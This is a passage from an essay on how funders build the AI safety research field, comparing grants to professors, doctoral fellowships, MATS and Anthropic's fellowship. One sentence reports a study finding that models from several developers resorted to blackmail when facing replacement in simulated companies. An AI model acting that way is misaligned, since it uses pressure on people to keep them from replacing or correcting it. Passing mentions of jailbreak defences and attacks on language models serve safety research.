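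Governments have still acted on the idea that well-known professors draw others into a field. McHale et al. note that Science Foundation Ireland planned to recruit 20 world-class researchers a year if it had the money.

For AI safety, this evidence applies most directly to grants that help a university hire someone. A new professor whose main subject is safety gives good recruits more reason to come than an existing professor who adds a safety project. The gain for related colleagues and the loss for unrelated ones also suggest that a safety professor does more good alongside people working on similar problems than alone.

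### How law and economics spread

Reputation can also spread from one university to another. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) studied the history of other young fields for lessons Open Philanthropy could use, mainly in AI. One case is law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s and owed much of its early growth to one organiser, Henry Manne.

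Manne taught economics to law professors in seminars lasting several weeks. He also brought in newcomers through fellowships that helped economics students take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows went on to academic posts, mostly in law schools. In the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative philanthropy that had learned about law and economics from Manne, began paying for programmes in the subject at leading law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up. Between 1986 and 1989 eight more, including Stanford and Columbia, started programmes with Olin money.

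This is close to what supporters of grants to professors predict, but prestige only made the other law schools willing to take part, and Olin still had to pay for their programmes. From 1985 to 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field, or more than $9 million in 2017 prices, which is less than Open Philanthropy's second grant to Russell's centre.

Law and economics also offered newcomers unusually easy successes. Douglas Baird, who became dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure for pointing out, in effect, that in bankruptcy a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Newcomers to alignment have not had such easy successes. Muehlhauser relied mainly on one historian, Steven Teles, spent less than ten hours on the case and warned that his impressions might be wrong. He concluded more broadly that the obvious ways to build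 an academic field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, often work.

### Newcomers with other aims

A field that becomes respectable also attracts people who don't share its founders' purpose. Conservative foundations paid for much of law and economics, yet Muehlhauser notes that many of its scholars lean left or simply wanted to make law more empirical. The Olin Foundation kept funding the field for more than a decade, so it was presumably content with this, since an economic analysis of a legal rule could serve the foundation's purpose whatever the analyst's politics.

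Some safety work is also useful whatever its motive. Breaking a weak defence against jailbreaks, for example, helps even if the researcher only wanted a publication. Motive matters more in choosing which problem to study, because someone who joined for the grants and jobs has no particular reason to prefer problems that bear on severe harm. Even the researchers Gates found open to alignment commonly wanted to know how it overlapped with their own work, which is reasonable but is also how redirection starts.

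Suppose a field has 100 researchers, all working to prevent severe harm. Respectability brings in 300 more, and a third of them share that aim. Twice as many people now work on severe harm, which is a gain, but they make up only half of the field. If a funder picks three reviewers at random, the chance that most of them share the original aim falls from 100% to 50%. Those reviewers help decide what counts as good safety research, and students notice which papers they accept.

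A new field can lose its name to established scientists even when its advocates keep them at a distance. "Nanotechnology" once referred to Eric Drexler's molecular machines but came to mean the work of chemists and materials scientists. Muehlhauser suspects that the machines' early advocates made matters worse by courting the public before they had done much technical work and by dismissing the neighbouring sciences, whose members then kept them out. He is very unsure how much this mattered, since the machines may not be feasible.

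A philanthropic funder can limit dilution by choosing reviewers who understand the funder's purpose, or by choosing recipients itself. A government agency that relies on ordinary peer review has less freedom to do either. Russell could suggest what the National Science Foundation should request in its call for proposals, but other academics would judge which proposals met the request.

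## What becomes of committed early-career researchers

A funder worried that a growing field will attract people with other aims can choose students who share its own. Open Philanthropy began doing this with its doctoral fellowship in 2018. Most of its earlier fellows have finished their doctorates, so their careers offer some evidence on whether early commitment lasts.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

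| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Expected cost | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not given | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $8.7 million on these 40 people, which is less than its second grant to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. The 2022 class was cheap partly because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five fellows, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*. Some fellows were also well into their doctorates, including Adam Gleave, who was in his fifth year.

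In 2021, about one in 100 applicants won an Open Phil AI Fellowship. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* gives the number of fellows as four but profiles five people, and five fellows would make the success rate about one in 80.

The selection criteria hardly changed over the five years. They mostly concerned academic ability, and the only other one was an interest in AI's long-term effects, which any applicant can claim. Open Philanthropy centred its suggested topics on alignment but encouraged applications on others. Some fellows may therefore have been chosen mainly for ability, which makes the fellowship an imperfect test of what happens to committed students.

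The profiles that the funder published with each award suggest that few fellows were committed to AI safety at first. In Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*, only two of the ten profiles mention AI safety or getting AI to follow human values or preferences. One of the others describes work on making machine learning cheaper. Eight of the 11 profiles of the 2022 fellows mention safety or following human values or preferences, so either the funder had become stricter or more committed students were applying.

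The 2022 class is the last in the grants database of Open Philanthropy, which doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it paused the scheme. It may have thought the scheme less necessary because the Future of Life Institute was by then running a similar one, but that is a guess.

### Where the 2020 and 2021 fellows went

The next table sorts the 15 people profiled in these two classes by their latest publicly known work, in many cases as of 2025. "Mainly AI safety" means that the person's job or recent research is largely about preventing serious harm from advanced AI. "Partly" means that a good share of their research bears on that aim. The sorting doesn't depend on the employer, so leaving a university doesn't count against anyone.

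| Latest known work | 2020 class | 2021 class |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly AI safety | Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Ethan Perez (Anthropic), Dami Choi (Transluce) | Collin Burns (formerly OpenAI and Anthropic), Jesse Mu (Anthropic) |
| Partly | Alex Tamkin (Anthropic), Peter Henderson (Princeton), Leqi Liu (University of Texas at Austin) | Tan Zhi-Xuan (National University of Singapore) |
| Other | Clare Lyle (Google DeepMind), Cody Coleman (Coactive AI), Stanislav Fort (AISLE, a software security company), Frances Ding (protein design) | Jared Quincy Davis (Foundry, a cloud computing company), Meena Jagadeesan (machine learning and economics) |

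By the strict rule, five of the 15 fellows work on safety, or nine if those who do so partly are included. Of the 15 former doctoral students on the alumni list of Russell's centre, eight had jobs plainly about safety. Hendrycks is in both groups, and students chose the centre knowing its subject. Even so, students in a laboratory devoted to safety seem to have gone on to safety careers at least as often as people who won a competitive fellowship.

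Several cases are hard to classify. Tamkin works on understanding and controlling large language models, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Alex Tamkin*. His 2025 papers, listed in dblp's bibliography *Alex Tamkin*, include one on which economic tasks people use AI for. That research may help governments prepare for AI, but it is not closely related to preventing a catastrophe. Ding moved further from that goal, with publications in *Frances Ding* that run from predicting the effects of algorithmic decisions to a 2024 thesis covering fairness and protein design.

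The fellows' descriptions of their research at the time of the award predicted their later work fairly well. Four of the 15 profiles, those of Hendrycks, Liu, Burns and Tan, mention safety or human values, goals or preferences. Two of these four people now work mainly on safety and two partly. Of the other 11, three work mainly on safety, two partly and six on something else. The numbers are small and sorting people into categories involves judgement, but the results support the claim that people who start out working on safety tend to stay with it.

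They don't show that the money was well spent on those four, who would probably have stayed anyway. The fellowship could have made more difference to the three whose profiles did not mention these subjects but who later made safety their main work. Choi's profile described making the training of neural networks faster, more reliable and easier to interpret. In January 2024 she began a six-month fellowship at Constellation, a Berkeley centre for AI safety research, and that August she joined Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, according to *Dami Choi CV*. The Constellation fellowship may have done more than the earlier one to move her into safety work.

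None of the five people who work mainly on safety is a university professor. Henderson, Liu, Tan and Jagadeesan have stayed in academic research, but only the first three work partly on safety. This evidence suggests that funding doctoral students is a slow way to get new safety supervisors into universities, though two classes are too few to be sure.

### The Buterin fellowships

The Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowships use a narrower test. Applicants must intend to work on AI existential safety, which the institute defines as research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, or technical research that could help reduce that risk to extremely low levels. Preventing crashes by self-driving cars counts only if it is part of a coherent plan to apply the results to existential risk. Making AI systems more competent in general does not count, and Coleman's work on cheaper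 machine learning would not have qualified.

Requiring a supportive supervisor protects students from professors who would steer them elsewhere, but it limits the scheme to universities that have such a professor. The doctoral programme has had 15 fellows: eight in 2022, three in 2023 and two in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy shared the cost of five of the 2022 fellows, so the two schemes together supported about 50 different doctoral students.

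The institute has said its fellows made a deep and lasting impact but has published little to measure it by. Of the 15 papers it lists under the programme's results, 11 come from the laboratory of one fellow, Zhijing Jin, now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Jin had funding from both schemes as a student and was running a laboratory within about three years, much as supporters of early-career funding hope. However, the papers include one on political bias in language models and another on how content moderation differs between countries. Both may be good research, but it isn't obvious that either would meet the fellowship's own definition.

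Another listed paper examines the weaknesses of training AI with human feedback. Three members of the 2022 class co-wrote it: Stephen Casper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cynthia Chen at ETH Zurich and Usman Anwar at Cambridge. This is some evidence that a fellowship can bring together people who would otherwise be the only safety researchers in their departments.

The Future of Life Institute has paused all its fellowships. It says in *Fellowships* that it will take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and it gives no date for reopening. Both doctoral schemes are now closed to new applicants, so a committed student depends more on a supervisor's grants than in 2022.

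### MATS and its alumni

MATS takes newcomers for about three months instead of five years, so it has trained many more people. When it advertised its summer 2026 programme, it reported 446 fellows over four years. It said that about 80 per cent of alumni were working directly on AI safety or security and about 10 per cent had co-founded start-ups in the field.

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 replied, a response rate of 46 per cent, which implies about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78 per cent. If none of those who didn't reply worked on alignment, the true share would be 36 per cent. It was surely higher than that, but people who have left a field are less likely to answer questions about it.

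Independent research is also a precarious way to stay in the field. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful to continue. Another was a postdoc on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents had published alignment research, but not all of them had passed academic review, because LessWrong posts counted as publications and were the most common kind.

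MATS's own contribution is harder to establish. Among the respondents, 78 per cent said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme. Yet 30 per cent would have taken part without any stipend, for the mentors and colleagues. A funder may therefore achieve more by paying for more mentors than by raising stipends.

In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni replied to a later survey. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. When respondents explained how the programme had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. If the programme mainly helps people prove their ability, part of its effect is to change who gets scarce jobs. An organisation that hires a MATS alumnus might otherwise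 have hired somebody almost as good, in which case safety research gains only the difference between the two.

About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 MATS programme. Language models graded applications against set criteria. For empirical research, the score was 50 per cent research skills, 35 per cent technical execution and 15 per cent soft skills. MATS multiplied the research-skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Someone who scored 80 on everything would keep 80 with directly matching experience but fall to 64 with distant experience. Applicants also described their motivation, but it was not a separate part of the score that decided who reached the final stage. In practice MATS chooses people on ability and previous work, and mentors make the final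 choice.

MATS could learn more from these scores than it does from surveys by comparing the later careers of applicants who narrowly won a place with those of applicants who narrowly missed one.

### A company's own fellowship

Anthropic has run a fellowship in AI safety research since early 2025. The first group had 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and more than 80 per cent of them produced papers. Anthropic now reports more than 200 fellows in total, over 65 per cent of whom have published work from the fellowship. The rate may have fallen because the programme grew, or only because recent fellows have had less time to publish.

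Fellows work for four months on projects that Anthropic's researchers propose. Each receives a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Together these come to roughly $127,000 per person, more than the estimated cost of a graduate student for a year. The programme does not require a doctorate or previous experience in machine learning.

Some of the fellowship's results have been used unusually directly. Anthropic credits one fellow with a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing a handful of examples, and says it became a key component of the safeguards on its more capable models. Other fellows tested 16 models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers would resort to blackmail when they faced replacement. A university student could have done the blackmail study but could hardly have developed the jailbreak method.

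Anthropic reports that over 35 per cent of past fellows have gone on to work full-time on safety at the company, and that it has supported many more in doing so elsewhere. At that rate, 200 fellows would yield about 70 recruits, more than the total number of students on the Open Philanthropy and Buterin doctoral fellowships. The programme has also broadened. USC Viterbi (2026) lists tracks in machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning alongside those in safety and security, so a later figure for fellows who join the company could include people whose work has little to do with safety.

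### Leaving universities for AI companies

At least five of the 15 Open Philanthropy fellows have worked for companies that build the most capable models, and Perez, Mu and Burns did much of their safety research at such companies. A funder that counted only safety researchers in universities and non-profits would count two from the two classes, Hendrycks and Choi, rather than five.

People who count these moves as success argue that companies have the models and computing resources, and can change what they release. MATS generally classed alumni on company safety teams as working on alignment. One of them planned to pause a doctorate to join Anthropic, hoping to contribute directly to alignment research that would inform the company's policies and possibly governments' too, and also mentioned building savings. Some of the work can only be done inside companies because it involves production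 systems that outsiders cannot study, such as making a model refuse harmful requests without becoming worse at ordinary tasks.

The Future of Life Institute takes the opposite view. It considers a move from its fellowship to a company racing to build highly capable AI, even to the company's safety team, "a net negative for humanity" unless that company is pushing for strong binding regulation. New fellows must acknowledge this assessment. Those who join such a company within two years of finishing must also agree to give half their gross pay, including half of any shares, to a charity. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Some people doing this research can earn a salary of $400,000, in which case they would give $200,000 a year.

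The pledge asks students to give up far more than a low stipend does, but it tests their willingness to stay out of these companies more than their willingness to work on safety. A student who thinks the best safety research happens at Google DeepMind may be fully committed to the problem and still refuse the pledge. The institute's view depends on the judgement that safety staff help companies race by making their products easier to sell or their plans easier to defend. That could be true of some safety work but not of other work, such as research that reveals dangerous behaviour.

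A separate concern for philanthropists is whether a grant leads to safety research that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Companies can pay for training themselves, as Anthropic does, and would fill many of their safety posts without anyone's grant. A fellowship whose graduates mostly join companies may therefore improve the pool of applicants more than it increases the amount of safety research. Universities also lose potential supervisors when these graduates join companies, and this loss isn't reflected in counts of people working on safety.

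Working for a company can close off other jobs too. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Burns to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that assesses the risks of new models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while he was still joining. According to the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday, partly because officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration. That objection would not have arisen if he had spent those years at a university, though he might also have been a less obvious choice for the post.

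### Whether supervision limits growth

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that they saw many talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations with money to hire still held back, because each senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before supervision gets worse. They therefore preferred people who needed little supervision, which leaves juniors without the experience that would make them employable. MATS calls the study a synthesis of impressions, and because it trains junior researchers, it has an interest in concluding that training is the bottleneck.

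The shortage probably comes after short programmes, when several hundred people finish them each year and look for somewhere to continue. These programmes have grown quickly. Anthropic went from a dozen or so fellows to more than 200 in under two years, and MATS has moved to three fellowships a year. But guiding someone through a three-month project is a much smaller commitment than employing them or supervising a doctorate. A typical MATS intake has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so most mentors take only one or two people at a time.

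Adding mentors also works only if they have time. In the 2024 survey, the less valuable mentors generally had little time for their fellows or little mentoring experience. Alumni valued their peers at least as highly as their mentors. Of those surveyed, 82 per cent called peers a significant or the most valuable part of the programme, compared with 72 per cent for mentorship. A funder can supply peers more easily than mentors by bringing people together in one place, although people in a group with no experienced members may pick up one another's mistakes.

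The employers interviewed relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a reference from a safety researcher they trusted. They gave ordinary academic recommendations little weight because, as one said, every professor calls their students brilliant. This weakens one argument for funding established professors, since a famous machine-learning professor's name may help a student get a university post but do less for them at a safety organisation. Employers also found three-month projects too short to show whether someone could work independently or did well only under close guidance. A doctorate gives a supervisor years to find that out, but the supervisor's judgement helps the student only if employers trust it.

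Interviewees expected AI tools to make the shortage worse. Senior engineers notice a model's badly designed code, while junior ones often accept it. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to run experiments and more people with the judgement to choose research directions. If they are right, a scheme that mainly teaches newcomers to run other people's experiments is training them for jobs that may soon be scarce. Nobody had formally checked the accuracy of interviewees' predictions from a similar 2024 study, though its lead interviewer thought they were right in direction.

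### Steinhardt's grant

One way to increase supervision is to fund a new professor who is already committed. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years to Berkeley so that Jacob Steinhardt could pay students to work on robustness, on teaching AI systems what people value and on combining different people's preferences. That is about $370,000 a year, slightly more than Open Philanthropy was paying Stanford for Percy Liang's group, where Steinhardt had earned his doctorate. Open Philanthropy gave another $100,000 toward running his laboratory.

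Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out a research programme for the field, so the funder had little reason to fear that he would redirect the grant to other work. For the same reason, the grant can't have changed his interests much. But it could let him take on more students sooner, at a stage when a new professor has few other grants.

At $100,000 a year per student, the grant would pay for 11 student-years. Three of the 15 Open Philanthropy fellows profiled in 2020 and 2021 also named him as an adviser, and they had their own funding, which left more of his grant for other students. Of the three, Hendrycks went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, Ding turned to protein design, and Jagadeesan studies the incentives that machine-learning systems create. Even a committed supervisor evidently doesn't keep every student working on AI safety.

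Seven years after the grant, Steinhardt still works on safety, though no longer only as a professor. He co-founded Transluce, the non-profit Choi joined after her fellowship, and is its chief executive. MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt* lists both this post and his Berkeley professorship, and according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*, he still runs a leading research group at Berkeley. His students presumably get less of his time, but Transluce can hire researchers who have finished their doctorates and do not want to join a company.

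The grant to Steinhardt cost about as much as the whole 2021 class of fellows, two of whom now work mainly on safety. It helped build a laboratory that was still producing safety researchers long after the money had run out. This favours funding a committed new professor over funding students separately, but Steinhardt is among the most successful people in the field, so his case may not be typical.

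### What other sciences suggest

The result of the worked example depended largely on how many early-career researchers would leave without a grant. *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health with others who narrowly missed one. Missing out raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's system by more than 10 percentage points. Those who missed out but carried on later produced more highly cited work than the narrow winners.

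If AI safety were similar, most committed researchers would continue without any particular grant, and the case for funding them would be closer to the weaker version in the example. But the scientists in the study were well established, and few of them could have tripled their pay by leaving research. Someone between a degree and a first safety job has more tempting alternatives and would give up less by taking them. A grant probably matters more to that person, though perhaps not as much as applicants claim.

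Supporters of young researchers also argue that the young are more open to new ideas. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (2015), the economists Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya tested this on biomedical papers. They dated each term in a paper by its first appearance in the literature, and counted papers that used recent terms as trying out new ideas. Younger researchers did this more often than older ones.

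In biomedicine, the papers most likely to try new ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author. This supports paying for students, as Dewey wanted to do in 2017, but it also suggests that a young researcher working alone loses some of this advantage. TsviBT's proposal to free newcomers from supervision would give up that pairing.

However, the measure tracks the use of new vocabulary, so old work described in new terms would count as trying something new. Safety funders need to know whether researchers are pursuing the right ideas. The difference between young and old researchers may also be smaller in AI than in medicine, because new terms in AI spread within months and professors take them up as quickly as students.

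## How the time left affects the choice, and what funders do now

Training committed young people to become supervisors is much less useful if AI becomes dangerous within a few years. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. If that student becomes a professor two years later and admits students immediately, the first will graduate in about 2039. The first student of a professor newly appointed in 2027 will graduate in 2032 or 2033, while an established professor can move a current lab member to a new project within months.

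Forecasts of when AI will match people across most kinds of work differ by nearly two decades. The median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was June 2033 when Berger and Oehlsen wrote about Open Philanthropy's strategy in 2025. By July 2026 it was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported medians of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with unusually good forecasting records. Those medians use a more demanding definition and assume that such AI arrives before 2100.

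### What a short deadline favours

Suppose a new doctoral student trains for two years and then produces one unit of useful work a year, while an already skilled researcher produces one unit a year from the start. After three years, the student has produced one unit and the skilled researcher has produced three. After ten years, the totals are eight and ten, so the two years of training matter much less.

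A short deadline therefore favours skilled people, many of whom are not senior. A postdoc or fourth-year doctoral student can start as quickly as anyone, and probably sooner than a professor with teaching and committee work. A grant to a professor may also pay for newly admitted students, who need the same two years of training. The professor's older students have the skills but must finish theses on other subjects.

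In 2017 Dewey could answer the worry about time by pointing to the skills doctoral students already had, but he was planning for a longer period than many people now expect. He said Open Philanthropy increasingly thought it could make the biggest difference if transformative AI came soon, by which he meant within about 20 years. A student who began a doctorate that autumn would have graduated around 2022, with 15 of those years left. If the Metaculus median is right, a student who begins in 2027 will graduate in the year general AI arrives.

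Dewey's reply is still partly persuasive, because students do research long before they graduate. Dan Hendrycks was a doctoral student when he and his colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. But he was exceptional, and a funder can't count on a typical first-year student to influence a field before graduating.

Additionality can also offset the student's slow start. Suppose the skilled researcher in the example would have spent 60 per cent of their time on the problem without a grant, so the grant adds only 0.4 units a year. Suppose the student would have chosen a different career without one, so all of the student's work is extra. After three years, the skilled researcher's grant has added 1.2 units and the student's has added 1. After ten years, the figures are 4 and 8, if the skilled researcher still has funding and the student is still in the field. In this example, a funder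 who expects to have three years should be almost indifferent between the two, and one who expects to have ten should clearly prefer the student.

Shortening the doctorate to four years would help only a little, because the student in the example would graduate in 2031 instead of 2032. The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026) describes a US Department of Energy pilot for about 100 doctoral fellows on accelerated four-year programmes that combine AI with another science. The department plans to spend up to $100 million, most of which depends on Congress. The pilot is not about safety.

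Coefficient Giving has responded to the shortage of time mainly by supporting quicker training. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that society must build the field "on a deadline", and that the field lacks both people and institutions, whereas climate science has tens of thousands of researchers. Coefficient Giving funds or wants to fund early-career fellowships, self-study, and career advice for people who want to move quickly into useful work. It also lists graduate study, which is slower.

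The same uncertainty affects the choice of research topics. In its 2025 call for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for funding the work. First, AI systems might be able to do most office work within a few years, and developers would need ways to keep them under control. Second, later systems might far exceed human ability, and the methods that control the earlier ones would probably fail. The second problem needs fundamental research, which *A Call for AI Safety Research* acknowledges can take years or decades to yield usable techniques in any field. Open Philanthropy thought there might still be enough time. A doctorate suits the second problem much better than the first, so a funder's choice of people depends partly on which problem it is trying to solve.

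### What AI agents change

Training a student for two years makes less sense if software will soon do much of what the student is learning. AI agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing code, running an experiment and fixing errors. In its early 2025 call, Open Philanthropy judged that the best agents could match experts on some open-ended tasks that take a few hours, but failed at many tasks that an expert can finish in a day.

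By July 2026 agents could do the engineering for a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, came out much the same. Two projects are a small sample, and the judges had already worked on the same questions, which made them well qualified to spot mistakes but may also have made them less open to a different approach.

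One inference is that judgement is now scarcer than engineering, so money should go to people who can tell a good research question from a bad one. Suppose a project takes a student eight months of engineering and two months of deciding what to test and what the results mean, plus a week of the professor's time. Ten students then complete 12 projects a year, which take 12 weeks of supervision. If agents cut the engineering to one month, each project takes three months, and the same students could complete 40 a year, which would take 40 weeks of supervision. A professor who can spare only 12 weeks could then supervise three students instead of ten.

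One could also infer from the same numbers that committed juniors become more valuable. A junior researcher who can judge their own results would go from 1.2 projects a year to four, and would have less need of a large laboratory's engineers. Independent researchers would gain most, since they have always lacked colleagues to share the engineering.

Kirgis and colleagues did not compare students with professors, so both conclusions go beyond their evidence. The conclusions also depend on different assumptions about how much supervision juniors need. If most juniors need a supervisor to tell them whether a result means anything, agents worsen the shortage of supervisors. If many don't, agents make those juniors productive at low cost. The hiring managers and research leads whom MATS interviewed in 2025 mostly expected the first outcome, since they thought they would need fewer juniors to run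 experiments.

Seniority is only a rough guide to judgement about safety. A professor who has supervised 30 theses on image recognition will usually notice a badly designed experiment, but may know no better than a well-read student which experiments are relevant to severe harm. A funder who accepts that judgement is the scarce skill should look for direct signs of it, such as a past decision to drop a promising project for a good reason.

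Agents could also make judgement harder to acquire. Students have usually learned it by running experiments and finding out why they failed. If agents do that work, students may finish a doctorate with more papers but less understanding, unless their supervisors find another way to teach judgement. This is a guess, but it matters to anyone who funds students mainly to produce future supervisors.

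More of the money will probably go to computing, whoever receives it. Computing already accounts for nearly half of what Anthropic spends on each of its safety fellows. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered faster decisions on some grants for access to the most capable models and for cloud computing. These grants suit researchers who already have a salary, as most professors do.

### The 2025 call

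Open Philanthropy let established professors and newcomers compete for the same $40 million in 2025. Anyone could apply by sending a 300-word summary of an idea, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks. It encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant, partly to gauge demand for safety funding. For example, someone looking for a faculty job could ask for start-up money while still considering industry.

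An application this easy attracts newcomers, but it also attracts people who want to relabel existing work. To guard against this, Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its two reasons for funding the work. It advised people new to safety to read those reasons before choosing a topic, but told researchers with settled interests to start from the list of topics. Established professors could therefore go straight to the topic nearest their own, as Myers's study of medical researchers suggests they would.

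The topics probably mattered more than the applicant's career stage. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites. Four of the eight were in adversarial machine learning, which means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses and then fixing them. Established professors have years of experience with this kind of work. Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for three areas, including entirely new approaches to aligning AI that far exceeds human ability. TsviBT had wanted funders to pay newcomers to look for such approaches. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking by importance.

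Grant length also affected who could use the money. Grants for single projects would typically last six months to two years, long enough for a postdoc or for a professor who can combine several grants, but not for a new doctoral student. Research organisations could ask for general support or start-up funding. Open Philanthropy sent individuals who wanted to move into the field to a separate programme, open to people at any career stage.

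Like the 2022 round, the call had no quota for senior or early-career applicants, so how the $40 million was split between them depended on who applied and whose proposals the evaluators liked.

### Grants by nomination

FAR.AI and Schmidt Sciences don't accept applications for some of their awards. FAR.AI relies on experts to nominate researchers, and its *Grantmaking* page lists four recipients.

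Nicholas Tomlin of Berkeley is looking for ways to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess or Go better than any person. Wenbo Guo of the University of California, Santa Barbara, is building automated tests for attacks on language models, during training and afterwards. Ashwinee Panda of the University of Maryland works on making safety training harder to undo, and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich studies several ways of attacking very capable systems. Three of the four projects are about security against attack, which Open Philanthropy also favoured in its call. FAR.AI doesn't give the recipients' ranks or the size of their grants, so the division of its $12 million by career stage isn't public.

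Schmidt Sciences, by contrast, has separate awards for senior and early-career researchers. Its AI2050 fellowships, which began in 2022, support work on making AI beneficial by the middle of the century. According to its *Fellows Community*, the senior awards are for established leaders who have made significant contributions to their field, and the early-career awards are for postdocs and researchers who do not yet have tenure. Schmidt Sciences generally reserves five senior and 15 early-career awards a year, but has often given more. Through 2026 it had chosen 30 senior and 97 early-career fellows, so about three quarters were early-career.

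The money is split more evenly between the two groups than the fellows are. Schmidt Sciences offered the early-career fellows of 2023 up to $300,000 each over two years, or $150,000 a year. It announced up to $12 million over two years for the next cohort (Schmidt Sciences, 2024) and more than $18 million over three years for the one after (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) reports that the 2026 cohort will share up to $16 million over three years. None of these announcements gives the split between the two groups, so the table estimates it by assuming that early-career fellows still receive $150,000 a year.

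| Cohort | Senior fellows | Early-career fellows | Total announced | Estimated early-career share | Estimated sum per senior fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | $12 million | 50% | $1.2 million |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | $18 million | 53% | $1.2 million |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | $16 million | 62% | $1.0 million |

If the assumption holds, each senior fellow gets two to four times as much as an early-career fellow, and early-career fellows together get half the money or somewhat more. A larger early-career award would increase their share.

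Schmidt Sciences' early-career awards mostly go to new professors who have laboratories to staff, as Jacob Steinhardt did in 2019. Of the 21 people in the 2025 group, 18 were assistant professors or about to become assistant professors. Doctoral students can't win these awards. Steinhardt won one in 2023.

AI2050 also covers far more than safety. The 2025 senior fellows include a professor who plans to build an AI chemist, another who wants AI to reason about history, and Dawn Song of Berkeley, whose project on AI tools that write code and prove it correct and secure is much closer to safety. The 2026 cohort is just as mixed, and a fellow's career stage is a poor guide to their subject. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, senior fellow Francis Bach will develop a way for outsiders to check whether an AI system had enough evidence for its actions. Among the early-career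 fellows, Sahar Abdelnabi will work on the danger that AI agents trust one another too readily, while Akari Asai of Carnegie Mellon will study how agents can help with scientific discovery. The totals in the table therefore overstate what Schmidt Sciences spends on AI safety through these fellowships.

Nominations save a funder time and use the knowledge of people who have seen a researcher's work. They also tend to pick people whom other funders have already found. At least seven of AI2050's first 99 fellows are also Open Philanthropy grantees, including Stuart Russell, Percy Liang, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave. Tramèr has both a FAR.AI grant and a 2026 early-career fellowship. The overlap may only mean that several funders recognised the same good researchers, but any one funder probably has less effect on the plans of a researcher who has several. A committed newcomer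 whom no expert knows also has no way into either scheme.

### Public money, company fellowships and the rest

Britain's AI Security Institute bases eligibility for its Challenge Fund on a researcher's institution instead of career stage, so independent researchers with no institution don't qualify. According to the institute's *Grants*, the fund opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to researchers at universities and non-profits in any country. The largest award would pay for two or three student-years at the prices used in the worked example.

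The institute is unusual in asking directly for research that would not happen without its money. Applicants will say that their projects qualify, but those who are shortlisted work with one of the institute's own researchers to improve the proposal, which gives the institute a better chance of noticing a project that was going ahead anyway.

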